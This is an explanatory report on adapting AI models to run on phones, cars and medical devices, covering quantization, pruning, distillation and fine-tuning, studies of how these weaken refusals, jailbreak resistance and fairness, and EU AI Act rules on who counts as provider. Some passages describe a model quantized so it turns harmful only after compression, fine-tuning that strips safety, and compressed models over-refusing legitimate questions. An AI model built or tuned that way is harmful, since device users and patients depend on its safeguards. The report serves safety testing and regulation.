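# Who Answers for Safety When an AI Model Is Adapted to Run on a Device

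## Who handles a model on its way to a device, and what they change

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on a device rather than on a remote server. It lets a car's voice assistant work in a tunnel, and it lets a clinic keep a patient's photographs on the handheld device that took them. Many of these models began as general-purpose models that their developers trained for use in data centers. A phone or a car has far less memory and computing power, so somebody has to shrink the model before it will run there, and often somebody else retrains it for a particular job. Adaptation means any change to a model after its developer releases it.

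The developer tests the model it releases, but patients and passengers encounter an altered version, and the alterations can weaken safety behavior as well as accuracy. Several bodies of law affect who must test that version, share information about it, answer to regulators and pay for an injury, and they do not all place responsibility on the same company. Understanding why requires knowing who does what to the model.

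### Four parties and two toolchains

Four kinds of company usually handle the model. The model developer trains and releases the original. The chip vendor sells the processor and usually the software that converts models to run on it. The hardware maker builds the chip into a device, or into a module of one, such as a car's cockpit computer. The app integrator builds the model into a finished function or product for users.

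Qualcomm, whose processors run many Android phones, documents one way to put a model on its Dragonwing line of embedded chips. An engineer picks a model such as Meta's Llama 3 and runs an export script that downloads the weights and uploads them to Qualcomm's AI Hub service. The service compiles the model for the chip's neural processing unit, splits it into a part that reads the prompt and a part that generates the answer, and reduces its precision, by default to 4 bits. The engineer then copies the resulting files onto the device. Qualcomm also offers some models already converted. Its *Qwen3-8B* page offers Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model for download with 4-bit weights, ready for a Snapdragon phone chip. These files may be similar to those from a conversion started by a customer, but here the chip vendor itself distributes the altered model.

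Car projects can involve more companies. Awan (2026), in *Small language models power offline vehicle intelligence in Microsoft-FEV collaboration*, describes a project in which Microsoft supplies the small language model Phi-4-mini-instruct, the engineering company FEV fine-tunes it on synthetic data, and the result runs on NVIDIA's Drive AGX car computer. FEV has demonstrated a dashboard that drivers rearrange by voice and is exploring automated driving and driver monitoring. Among the partners NVIDIA lists for this kind of work, companies such as Bosch and Visteon supply the hardware platform, while others such as Cerence AI supply models and the software around them. NVIDIA provides the conversion tool itself. According to its *Accelerating LLM and VLM Inference for Automotive and Robotics*, the tool exports the model to a common file format, optionally quantizing it during export, then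 builds a version for the particular chip and runs it.

In NVIDIA's guide, developers fine-tune and validate the model in the cloud, and only afterwards quantize and prune it for the car. A pipeline that BMW built with Google Cloud as a proof of concept evaluates the model after compression, on hardware representative of the car's. Menzel and Kohl, in *Small models, high quality*, say it measures memory use, response time and the quality of answers, but they list no safety tests.

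The four parties don't always divide the work the same way, and one company can have several of these roles. In BMW's project, the carmaker did the quantizing and fine-tuning that a chip vendor or software supplier might do elsewhere. NVIDIA is both a chip vendor and a model developer. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* offers ready-made recipes for others to use in fine-tuning and quantizing its driving models.

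### The kinds of adaptation

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Most of those numbers are weights, the values that training sets, and developers commonly release them at 16 bits each. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. The software therefore chooses a scale for a group of weights, divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and keeps only the whole numbers and the scale. With a scale of 0.12, four weights might fare as follows:

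| Original weight | Divided by 0.12 | Stored whole number | Weight the device uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.84 |
| 0.31 | 2.58 | 3 | 0.36 |
| −0.05 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −0.50 | −4.17 | −4 | −0.48 |

Suppose the model multiplies these weights by the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1 and adds up the results. The original weights give 0.81, and the rounded ones give 1.08, a third more. Over thousands of weights such errors partly cancel, which is why 4-bit models still work. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 0.642 on four standard tests before 4-bit quantization and 0.630 after.

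Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers, ideally those that contribute least. A pruned model usually needs a short round of retraining, which some engineers call healing. In the same experiments, Qwen3-4B scored 0.622 after 30 percent pruning and retraining, so it still lost somewhat more than it did from rounding. Companies combine the techniques. *Optimizing Small Language Models for In-Vehicle Function-Calling* describes pruning, healing and quantizing Microsoft's Phi-3 mini so that it fitted a vehicle's hardware and could still operate the car's functions on request.

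In distillation, engineers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student is a separate model with its own weights, so it inherits the teacher's behavior only as far as the training examples convey it. NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models are partly meant for this use. On its *LLM Info* page, NVIDIA describes them as teachers that stay in the cloud, from which developers distill compact students for the car. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the license for the newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, lets carmakers and suppliers fine-tune it, build derivative models and redistribute them commercially.

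Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples from a narrower field, such as clinical notes or driving scenes, and can adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them, so a company can ship the same base model with different add-ons for different products.

Architectural changes alter the model's structure as well as the numbers in it. Engineers may remove layers, replace attention (the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word to the others) with something that needs less computation, or let the model stop early once an intermediate layer produces an answer with a high enough confidence score. Removing whole layers also counts as pruning, so the categories overlap.

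### Conversion can change the answers

Converting a model for a chip at full precision is close to a change of file format, but converting it to lower precision can change its decisions. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, put five public models through four widely used converters and compared every decision with the original model's. None of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed a decision, but the 8-bit conversions did. Some ruined accuracy, by as much as 84 points on one compact image classifier, which a routine check would catch. Others kept accuracy on images within a point of the original but still changed between 2.4 and 4.1 percent of the decisions. Accuracy scores don't show these changes because corrected mistakes and new ones offset each other. For example, one conversion of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and introduced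 114 new ones.

Part of the variation comes from calibration, the step in which the tool runs sample inputs through the model to choose its scales. AIMET, Qualcomm's open-source compression toolkit, includes this step and methods for recovering lost accuracy. Two engineers who follow the same instructions can get different models if they calibrate with different samples. Rane converted ResNet-50 twice with the same recipe but different samples of 256 images, and the resulting models disagreed on 3.4 percent of inputs.

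The chip can also change a model's answers. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same 8-bit file, with the same scales, on several processors. Processors that used the same routine for integer arithmetic gave the same answers for all 1,000 test images, while those that used different routines gave different answers for 35 to 42 of them, even though the full-precision model gave identical answers on every processor. Shin also gave two vendors' tools a model that already carried its own quantization settings. The compiler from the chip company DEEPX rejected it. Qualcomm's discarded the settings without warning, and accuracy fell from 75 percent to 0.5 percent, although the model compiled and ran without any error. Both chips gave correct results when the vendor's own software quantized the model. A hardware maker that wants to do so may therefore not be able to control quantization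 itself.

Vendors' recommended settings can go well beyond rounding. *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four edge chips on three image tasks. One vendor's recipe included fine-tuning. The full recommended setup also replaces the software that prepares inputs and interprets outputs. It was faster than a minimal 8-bit conversion in all 12 combinations of chip and task, but less accurate in eight.

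Almost all of this evidence concerns image models at 8 bits, and Shin had only one unit of each device. On the one text model in Rane's study, a small sentiment classifier, the 8-bit conversions that preserved accuracy changed 0.3 to 2.1 percent of its decisions. None of the three studies measured a 4-bit model that writes whole answers. Effects may be larger in such a model, because 4-bit rounding is coarser and because each word the model writes depends on the words before it, so one changed word can alter the rest of the answer.

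### One model, two products

This report uses a hypothetical case to examine the legal questions. A developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It has 8 billion parameters, reads text and images, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At 16 bits per weight, it needs about 16 gigabytes of memory. The chip vendor's toolkit quantizes it to 4 bits per weight, which reduces the memory needed to about 4 gigabytes. The hardware maker removes 8 of its 32 layers and retrains it briefly to repair the damage. The app integrator then fine-tunes it.

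The model ends up in two products. One is a handheld device for clinical triage. A nurse enters symptoms and takes a photograph, and the device suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The other product is a driving function in a car. The model interprets camera images, and its output influences how the car moves.

Each step has a commercial or published precedent described above, but using such a model for driving is less established than the other steps. FEV is still exploring it, and NVIDIA distills its model from one built for driving.

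Weights stored at 4 bits are awkward to retrain, because training makes adjustments smaller than the gaps between the 16 available values. Engineers instead train add-on matrices, or return to the 16-bit weights and run the vendor's converter again at the end. In the second case, the vendor's software sets the final weights after every other company has finished its work and possibly its tests.

### The European terms

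The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches some duties to models and others to systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that laws and standards define systems fairly often but rarely define models. For neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, quantizing a model or removing its layers changes the model, while adding a content filter changes only the system. The distinction can determine who is at fault. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components they had built into the system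 had elicited the content.

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Many of those duties begin when the model or system is placed on the market, meaning that it is first supplied in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free. In the running example, the developer places the model on the market when it releases the weights commercially, and a product containing the model is placed on the market later under another company's name.

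Intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The original 8-billion-parameter model has no medical purpose, but someone further down the chain gave the triage device one.

A conformity assessment is a pre-sale check that a product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer may do it alone for some products, but for riskier ones the law requires a third party, normally a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated.

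Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk, the strictest class allowed on the market, if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product requires a third-party assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of a safety component. The term now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. A feature that serves only convenience or user assistance has no safety function. FEV's voice-controlled dashboard would probably fall outside the definition for that reason, provided its failure endangered nobody, but the driving function would not.

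Annex I has two lists. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under those laws, alongside the medical rules. These requirements cover the triage device, assuming that it needs a notified body. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will relax AI Act requirements because a Section A law already gives equal protection, so the exact requirements for the device are not final. Section B includes the laws on vehicle approval and, since July 2026, machinery. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in those products. The substantive requirements are to come through each sector's own legislation, which for the driving function is vehicle approval law.

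### When the rules apply

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 9 December 2026 | The new EU product liability rules, for products that reach the market from then on |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as certain biometric systems |
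| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products under Annex I |

The July 2026 amendment delayed both high-risk dates, by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have more time to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

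Products already on sale can stay exempt for longer. If the triage device's maker lawfully sells even one unit before the high-risk rules apply to it, later units of the same type are exempt as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change after that date makes the full requirements apply, and replacing the device's model with a newly compressed one could count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

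## What compression and architectural change do to safety behavior

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether compressing a model makes a device less safe. Most test language models for a few behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around those refusals) and avoiding stereotypes. An adapted model shows a safety regression when it measurably does worse than the original on such behaviors. Some experiments found large regressions after quantization, others found almost none, and in a few the compressed model did better.

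### Conflicting results at 4 bits

The most reassuring results come from *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026). Prasad and Pal ran nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. A panel of six AI models judged about 322,000 responses. Attack success, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, stayed level or fell at 4 bits in seven of the nine models. In SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of the nine before compression, it rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety and can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

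*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives much more cause for concern. It examines whether a company can skip safety tests if a compressed model still answers well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, answer quality stayed within two points of the original's or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, answers matched the reference texts 8.5 points better than the original's, but refusals fell by 68 points. A team that checked quality first and tested safety only if it found a problem would probably have approved this version.

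Seven of those nine cases came from AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format popular for running models on laptops, changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, but one of the six still failed the study's wider checks.

Prasad and Pal also used AWQ for their 4-bit models, so neither bit width nor the choice of method explains the disagreement. The two studies used different judges and counted different things. The largest losses Kadadekar found were in refusals of plain harmful requests and were concentrated in very small models.

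Larger models may lose less safety when quantized. In *MOMAT* (2026), quantization raised attack success on a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.4 and 3.0 points on two sets of prompts, but slightly lowered it on a 13-billion-parameter model. This comparison includes only one model of each size. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no bit width that was safe for all of them.

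That last study also left the weights unchanged and instead quantized the key-value cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results for the words it has already processed. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals this way, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3 percent. Whoever configures the software on the device can therefore weaken refusals without changing the model file.

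### Why two 4-bit versions behave differently

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) offers the best explanation so far for the disagreement. It compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions in two situations. In one, the researcher supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and the model continued it. In the other, the model received jailbreak prompts and wrote its reply from the beginning.

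The effects of 4-bit compression went in opposite directions. When the reply had already begun, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2 percent of requests, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change when the reply had already begun, but its 4-bit version complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 percent. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either measure.

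The compressed Llama model had not become better at recognizing harm, although its result looks like an improvement. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, though Kaya treats this comparison as exploratory. Such refusals could matter in the triage device because a nurse's legitimate question about an overdose can resemble a dangerous one.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effects. Rounding adds a small error to each weight. Kaya shuffled those errors among neighboring weights, or replaced them with random noise of equal size, and tested the models again. Across six of these versions, the average change was close to zero in both models, up 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and down 1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Reversing the sign of the real errors moved the estimates in the opposite direction, and making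 the errors larger or smaller changed behavior roughly in proportion. So the shifts came from the pattern of the rounding errors, not just their size.

Two 4-bit versions of one model can behave differently because quantization methods affect behavior in different ways. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B, however, refused 22.7 points less often than the original. The two researchers made their AWQ versions with different software and used different prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but one result could not have been predicted from the other.

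The usual technical check would have missed some of these changes. When Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's ability to predict text barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. Kadadekar also tested four kinds of measurement taken inside the models, and none reliably identified the dangerous versions. A simpler screen, based on changes in the wording of refusals, flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous cases, but Kadadekar had tuned it on the same data, so it might do worse elsewhere.

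The evidence is more reassuring at 8 bits, with some exceptions. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions showed a statistically significant change in any measured rate after correction for the number of tests. But in the cache study, a common 8-bit cache format reversed 30.3 percent of the decisions counted for Qwen-2.5-7B. Kaya's study also covers only three small models and leaves out chip vendors' own conversion pipelines, which phone or car makers would often use.

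A separate risk is deliberate tampering. Kaya, citing earlier work, notes that someone upstream can prepare a model that seems harmless until a later company quantizes it.

### How averages hide regressions

The overall rate of harmful replies can stay nearly the same while many individual replies change. The 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B received a different safety label on 9.6 percent of Kaya's prompts, but the share of harmful replies moved by only 0.7 points. The changes in each direction nearly canceled out, as they did in the image classifiers that Rane converted. Most of the changes in Kaya's data seem to be noise around borderline prompts. They would be more serious if the new errors all affected one kind of user or request.

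Results for different models can cancel out too. Kaya counted the prompts on which the original and the 4-bit version received different labels in the forced-start test. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit version gave the harmful reply in 68 cases and the original in 33, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Pooling all three models gives 138 against 112, which chance could easily produce, so the change in Qwen2.5-3B can't be seen from the pooled figures alone.

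Kadadekar found the same problem in the relationship between quality and safety. The study paired each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all. In every pair, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so a correlation calculated across all the models is little help in predicting how they will move in another model.

Averages also conceal differences between demographic groups. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) summarizes a study in which Hua, Lotfi and Chen tested 50 quantized models on 13 bias benchmarks. Up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while the overall bias scores moved by less than 2 percent. Differences between groups reached 18.6 percent. Answers the original model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *Why Do Some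 Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that quantization disproportionately harms performance on certain inputs.

The triage device could make more mistakes about older patients, or about a skin condition on dark skin, even if its average performance stayed the same. A test would reveal this only if it reported results for those groups separately and included enough cases from each.

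### Tests that miss open-ended answers

The form of a test can matter as much as the group it covers. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports experiments on open-weight models including Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. Compressed models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions, but when they were asked open questions in eight languages, about a quarter of their answers contained stereotypes. One prompt asked how to deal with tenants who were late with the rent, some of them students and some middle-aged.

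This is better evidence that short tests miss biased answers than that compression causes them. The rate stayed between about 24 and 27 percent at every compression level Ferrara examined, and whether it rose with compression depended on which AI model judged the answers. *QuantiBias* (2026), the study behind the article, finds the clearest increases in versions compressed to fewer than 3 bits per weight, below the 4 bits that Qualcomm's tools use by default. The research that found more bias after quantization therefore conflicts with Prasad and Pal less than it first seems to. Prasad and Pal measured how often attacks succeeded, and a model can keep resisting attacks while its ordinary answers get worse.

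### Unreliable judges and unstable answers

Researchers usually have another AI model label the responses, because hundreds of thousands are too many for people to read. In Kaya's check, the automated judge agreed with human labels on 78 to 90 percent of replies, depending on the model. In the forced-start test, the judge labeled 21.1 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3 percent in the human labels. Many replies began with what looked like a refusal, started to comply, and then reached the length limit. The judge tended not to label these as harmful, although they were harmful according to the human labels.

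The choice of labels also changed the size of the regression. After quantization, the increase was 6.2 points using the judge's labels and 19.4 points (margin of error 6 to 33) using the human labels. A regulator with a 10-point limit would find the increase acceptable by the judge's labels but too large by the human labels. The human labels have their own weakness, since only Kaya made them.

Judges can also flag changes that aren't real. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, to label bias changes. On some datasets only 40 to 55 percent of the changes it flagged were real, so the study treats its rates for those datasets as upper limits. Keyword searches, which look for phrases such as "I can't help", can be less reliable still. For one version of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar's keyword search and AI judge differed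 by 65 percentage points on how often the model refused. However, a second AI judge confirmed all ten of Kadadekar's dangerous and nearly dangerous cases, so they are unlikely to be errors peculiar to one judge.

A broken model can get a perfect score on a test that counts only unsafe answers. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), a quantized version of Gemma-7B gave no unsafe answers to a set of English jailbreak prompts, but it gave no safe answers either, because 99.8 percent of its output was invalid. Most other versions of Gemma-7B in the same test scored within a point of the original.

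The temperature setting adds further variation. For vulnerable models in Prasad and Pal's experiments, a measure of how often safety decisions changed reached 53.0 percent at the highest temperature, even where average attack success changed little. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that these changes rose from 5.1 to 23.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B as the temperature went from 0 to 1. Testing one answer per prompt is therefore weak evidence of how safely a product behaves at a high temperature. The app integrator may choose the temperature after everyone else has finished testing.

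### Pruning and distillation

Rath and Maliakkal pruned three models by three methods, removing from 10 to 70 percent of the weights, and compared each pruned model with its original on five kinds of bias. They used questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a model might be told about an older and a younger applicant and asked which one was forgetful, when the right answer is that nobody can tell. Of the 180 comparisons, 141 showed a statistically significant difference.

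The most striking result came from removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda, a method that keeps the weights most active on sample text. Perplexity rose by only 3.5 percent, but the share of answers that followed a stereotype rose from 28 to 52 percent. Random guessing would have given 33 percent, so the pruned model was favoring stereotypes, not just guessing. Of the questions that the original model had never answered with a stereotype, 41 percent now sometimes drew one.

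Pruning was less uniformly harmful than the total of 141 suggests. A third of the comparisons involve removing weights at random, which ruined the models' language ability, and nobody would ship a model pruned that way. When pruned with Wanda at the same 50 percent level, Gemma-2-9B gave stereotyped answers at an unchanged rate and Phi-3.5-mini gave slightly fewer. At 70 percent, all three models got worse.

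There is also the practical objection that Rath and Maliakkal set scattered weights to zero without removing them, which saved no storage or time on the hardware they used. They did not test removing whole neurons or layers, which a hardware maker short of memory would usually do instead.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, suggest why a careful pruning method can still damage safety. Such methods keep the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks, and the weights behind a refusal may contribute little to those tasks. Other experiments support the view that the choice of weights matters. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) removed 30 percent of three models' structure and got refusal rates up to 50 percent higher when the method protected the parts involved in refusing. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) chose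 what to remove to make a model safer, and the model's refusal rate on one test set rose from 55.7 to 93.2 percent.

The broadest comparison is *UNICOMP*, by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP 2026. It tests seven compression techniques, covering pruning, quantization and distillation, on more than 40 datasets. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the original model's score, so 100 means no change. The safety score combines how well a model resists jailbreaks, refuses misuse and avoids refusing harmless requests.

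| Technique | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, safety | Qwen-2.5-7B, knowledge | Qwen-2.5-7B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights pruned | 84 | 101 | 90 | 77 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 100 | 98 | 99 | 93 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100 | 84 | 99 | 87 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97 | 102 | 100 | 96 |
| Minitron, half the layers removed, then distilled | 92 | 86 | not tested | not tested |
| Low-Rank Clone, distilled | not tested | not tested | 92 | 72 |

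GPTQ left Llama's knowledge intact but lowered its safety score by 16 percent. Pruning with Wanda preserved Llama's safety score but reduced its knowledge. The pruned model also kept only 40 percent of its reasoning score, and a model that can no longer work through a problem may be worse at carrying out harmful requests. On Qwen, the same pruning lowered the safety score by almost a quarter. Across all 17 combinations of technique and model, the correlation between retained performance and retained safety was effectively zero (−0.04). Truthfulness and robustness tracked performance closely, so a good capability result is informative about them but not about safety.

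A single safety score can also miss gains or losses on other measures. The distilled Qwen model in the last row had the lowest safety score of any combination, but its fairness score was 24 percent above the original's. AWQ cut Llama's fairness score by a third and raised Qwen's slightly. Von Rad and colleagues checked their two automated judges against human labels on 200 examples and found 97 and 91 percent agreement, so judging errors probably don't explain differences this large. The main results still come from just two models.

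### Removing layers and other changes of structure

The Minitron model in the table is the closest match to the hardware maker's step in the running example. Its developers removed the second half of Llama's layers and trained what remained to imitate the original. It kept 92 percent of the original's knowledge score but only 47 percent of its reasoning score and 62 percent of its privacy score. A variant that kept all its layers but made them narrower had a similar safety score, 84 against 86, and did better at reasoning. Both had substantial retraining, so the scores don't show how much of the change came from removing parts and how much from retraining. The hardware maker removes a quarter of the layers, not half, and retrains only briefly, so its results could be better or worse.

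Compression's effect on refusals may depend on which layers it removes. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from models with safety training into versions without it, to see which parts transferred the refusals. Blocks in the middle of the network transferred most of the refusal behavior, mainly through the layers that process each word separately rather than through attention. The blocks also interacted, so adding one more from the safety-trained model sometimes reduced refusals. This makes it hard to predict the effect of removing several layers from tests that remove one at a time.

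There is little evidence about other architectural changes. None of the experiments in this section isolates the effect of early exit, removing experts (the specialized sub-networks that some models switch between) or replacing attention. There are reasons to expect these changes to affect safety behavior. A model that stops early on some inputs might skip layers that its refusals depend on, perhaps only for easy inputs. If particular experts handle rare requests, a company that removes the least-used experts could remove the ones those requests need. These are hypotheses, and given the quantization results, neither harm nor harmlessness should be assumed without testing.

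### Rare objects in driving

For a driving function, overlooking a wheelchair user at dusk matters more than failing to refuse a harmful request. Research on compressed image models gives some reason to worry about such rare cases. Rath and Maliakkal review earlier work in which pruned image classifiers lost the most accuracy on unusual images and underrepresented groups, and heavily pruned ones became less certain and more biased. *LLM Inference Unveiled*, a 2024 survey, describes a similar pattern in quantized networks, which often make errors on rare subgroups where the model had been relying on shortcuts in the context.

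Overall accuracy can barely change even when compression makes a model much worse at detecting a small group. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 objects, 50 of them wheelchair users. The original model detects 45 of the 50, and the compressed one detects 25. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, which most engineers would accept, although the model now misses half of the wheelchair users.

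None of these studies tested a driving model, so they can't show how often real driving models lose rare objects in this way. Rane's conversions of image classifiers show that the averages are compatible with such losses. A carmaker would need results for the exact version that runs in the car, broken down by type of object and by conditions such as rain and darkness.

### Fine-tuning can matter more than compression

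In the running example, the app integrator fine-tunes the model after other companies have compressed it, and this step may damage safety the most. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separates the effect of new training material from the effect of the procedure, which includes quantization and LoRA. Retraining a model on its own answers eventually reduced safety slightly, but training on new material did considerably more harm.

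*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026), a short paper with early results, compares the harm from fine-tuning with the harm from quantization. Le fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 89 percent of the time against the full-precision model and 84 percent against the quantized one. A method that steers the added weights back toward the original safety training reduced both figures to 0.2 percent. Few app integrators would train on harmful examples on purpose, but the paper also describes an earlier experiment in which harmless-looking examples that told a model to be absolutely obedient raised its rate of harmful answers to 87 percent.

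A test that the chip vendor runs after quantization can't establish the safety of what the app integrator ships, because it doesn't cover later fine-tuning. Testing the fine-tuned model before its final conversion misses any changes in safety behavior that the conversion causes.

### When the original developer does the compressing

Meta avoided both gaps with Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a small safety classifier that it released in 2024 to run on phones and screen messages to and from a chatbot. *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta did all the adaptation itself. It removed 4 of the model's 16 layers, the same proportion as in the running example, and narrowed the rest. It trained the model with 4-bit rounding applied, so that the weights could adjust to it, and used a larger Llama Guard model as a teacher. Because the classifier needs only 20 different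 output tokens, Meta also cut the other 128,000 or so from its output layer. The model shrank from 2.8 gigabytes to 0.44 and ran on an ordinary Motorola phone.

Meta then tested the finished model. In English, its F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, was 0.904, slightly better than the uncompressed classifier's 0.899. Results in other languages were mixed. In French, the F1 score fell from 0.939 to 0.873, and the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged rose from 1.2 to 7.2 percent. The paper counts five of eight non-English languages as equal or better, but its figures show only four, with German slightly lower than before compression. False alarms increased in six of the eight and decreased in none.

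Even with the original developer in charge, an English-only test would have missed a regression. The English result doesn't prove that compression was harmless, because better training may have offset some of the damage. Meta compressed the model before and during its safety training, not afterwards, and learning from the teacher model added 1.3 points to the F1 score. A company adapting the model later would rarely have Meta's training data, teacher model and internal test set.

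With its classifier, Meta showed that one company can compress a model and test the result for safety, but its approach depended on controlling every step. Since then, on-device projects such as those of Qualcomm, NVIDIA and BMW have divided these jobs differently.

### What a legal test can't assume

These experiments give little support for laws that sort adaptations by type, for example by treating quantization as routine and layer removal as creating a new model. One 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B lost most of its refusals, while Q4_K_M versions, which are also 4-bit, barely changed. Pruning half the weights made one model much more prone to stereotypes but did not affect stereotyping in another. Bit width, the share of weights removed and retained accuracy are easy to document, but none reliably predicts a safety regression. Changing the cache format can also cause a regression without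 altering the model.

The effect on safety behavior depends on the model, the method and the measure, so the type of change alone does not predict it. A legal test based on the actual effect would require someone to compare the version on the device with the original, using enough prompts or images to distinguish a real change from noise. The test would also have to specify which behavior counts, since the same compressed model can refuse more jailbreaks than the original but also fail more legitimate users.

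## When changing a general-purpose model makes a company its provider

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and its recitals accept that another company can modify such a model into a new one. The Act does not specify how large the modification has to be, so the European Commission, which enforces these duties, set a threshold based on computation. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. None of the steps in the running example comes near that threshold.

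The rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They don't cover other EU laws, including those on liability.

The European Commission does not seem to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In May 2026 the download page still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the same threshold as the 2025 version, so the dates are probably mistakes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports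 that the AI Office is drafting further guidelines on modified high-risk systems and on responsibilities along the value chain.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

Under the Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. Nobody can list all those tasks in advance, so the Commission's indicator is whether the model took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This indicator can misclassify models. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, while an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training fell below the 10²³ threshold.

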